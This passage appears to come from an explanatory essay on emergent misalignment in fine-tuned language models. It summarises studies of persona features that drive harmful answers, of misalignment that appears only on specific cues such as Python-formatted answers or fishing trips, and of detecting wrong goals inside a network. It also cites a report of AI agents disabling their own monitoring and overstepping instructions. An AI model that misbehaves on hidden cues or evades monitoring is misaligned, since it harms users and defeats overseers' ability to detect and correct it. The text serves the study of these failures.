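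*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the persona account. Changing the strength of single features in four open models made aligned models give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. The experiment shows that these features can cause misbehaviour, but fine-tuning might also cause it in other ways.

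Nadaf therefore blocked a set of persona-related activity throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so the block may simply have stopped it from learning much. In the one model he studied, training on insecure code requested for a course caused at least as many bad answers as training on the original requests, so Betley and colleagues' contrast may not hold for smaller models.

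The two accounts are easier to reconcile if fine-tuning teaches a model to act like a bad character mainly when a question resembles the training examples. Such a model could show Li and colleagues' trend, whereas one that acted like a bad character everywhere would not. Combining all kinds of misbehaviour into one score makes this dependence on the question harder to see. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

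The problem also arises outside experiments. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for why some of its agents had overstepped their instructions.

### Wrong goals that have produced no error

All these inferences start from an agent's mistakes. While the coin stayed at the end of the level, the CoinRun agent collected it reliably, and its mistakes gave no sign that it had learned the wrong goal. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this problem, in which training that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce a capable agent with the wrong one.

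Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how easily a test can miss such a goal in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But a model trained with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when told to write its answers as Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7 per cent of the time if the user was bored on a fishing trip.

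Some of the apparent fixes had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for educational purposes, and it misbehaved when a test question mentioned education. Models fine-tuned with prompts that described bad behaviour as acceptable also misbehaved when a later prompt resembled those prompts, even if it had the opposite meaning.

These researchers knew what to ask about because they had chosen the training data. A developer who doesn't know that some of the data is bad has no reason to ask about fishing trips, and a random sample of conversations can easily miss a rare cue. An agent with access to important systems could do damage in the first conversation that contains the cue.

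Looking inside the network could reveal a wrong goal before it causes an error. Wang and colleagues report that their toxic persona feature sometimes detected misalignment caused by a training procedure before their test questions did. But they found that feature by comparing ordinary models with models that had already misbehaved, so it may not respond to a different kind of wrong goal.
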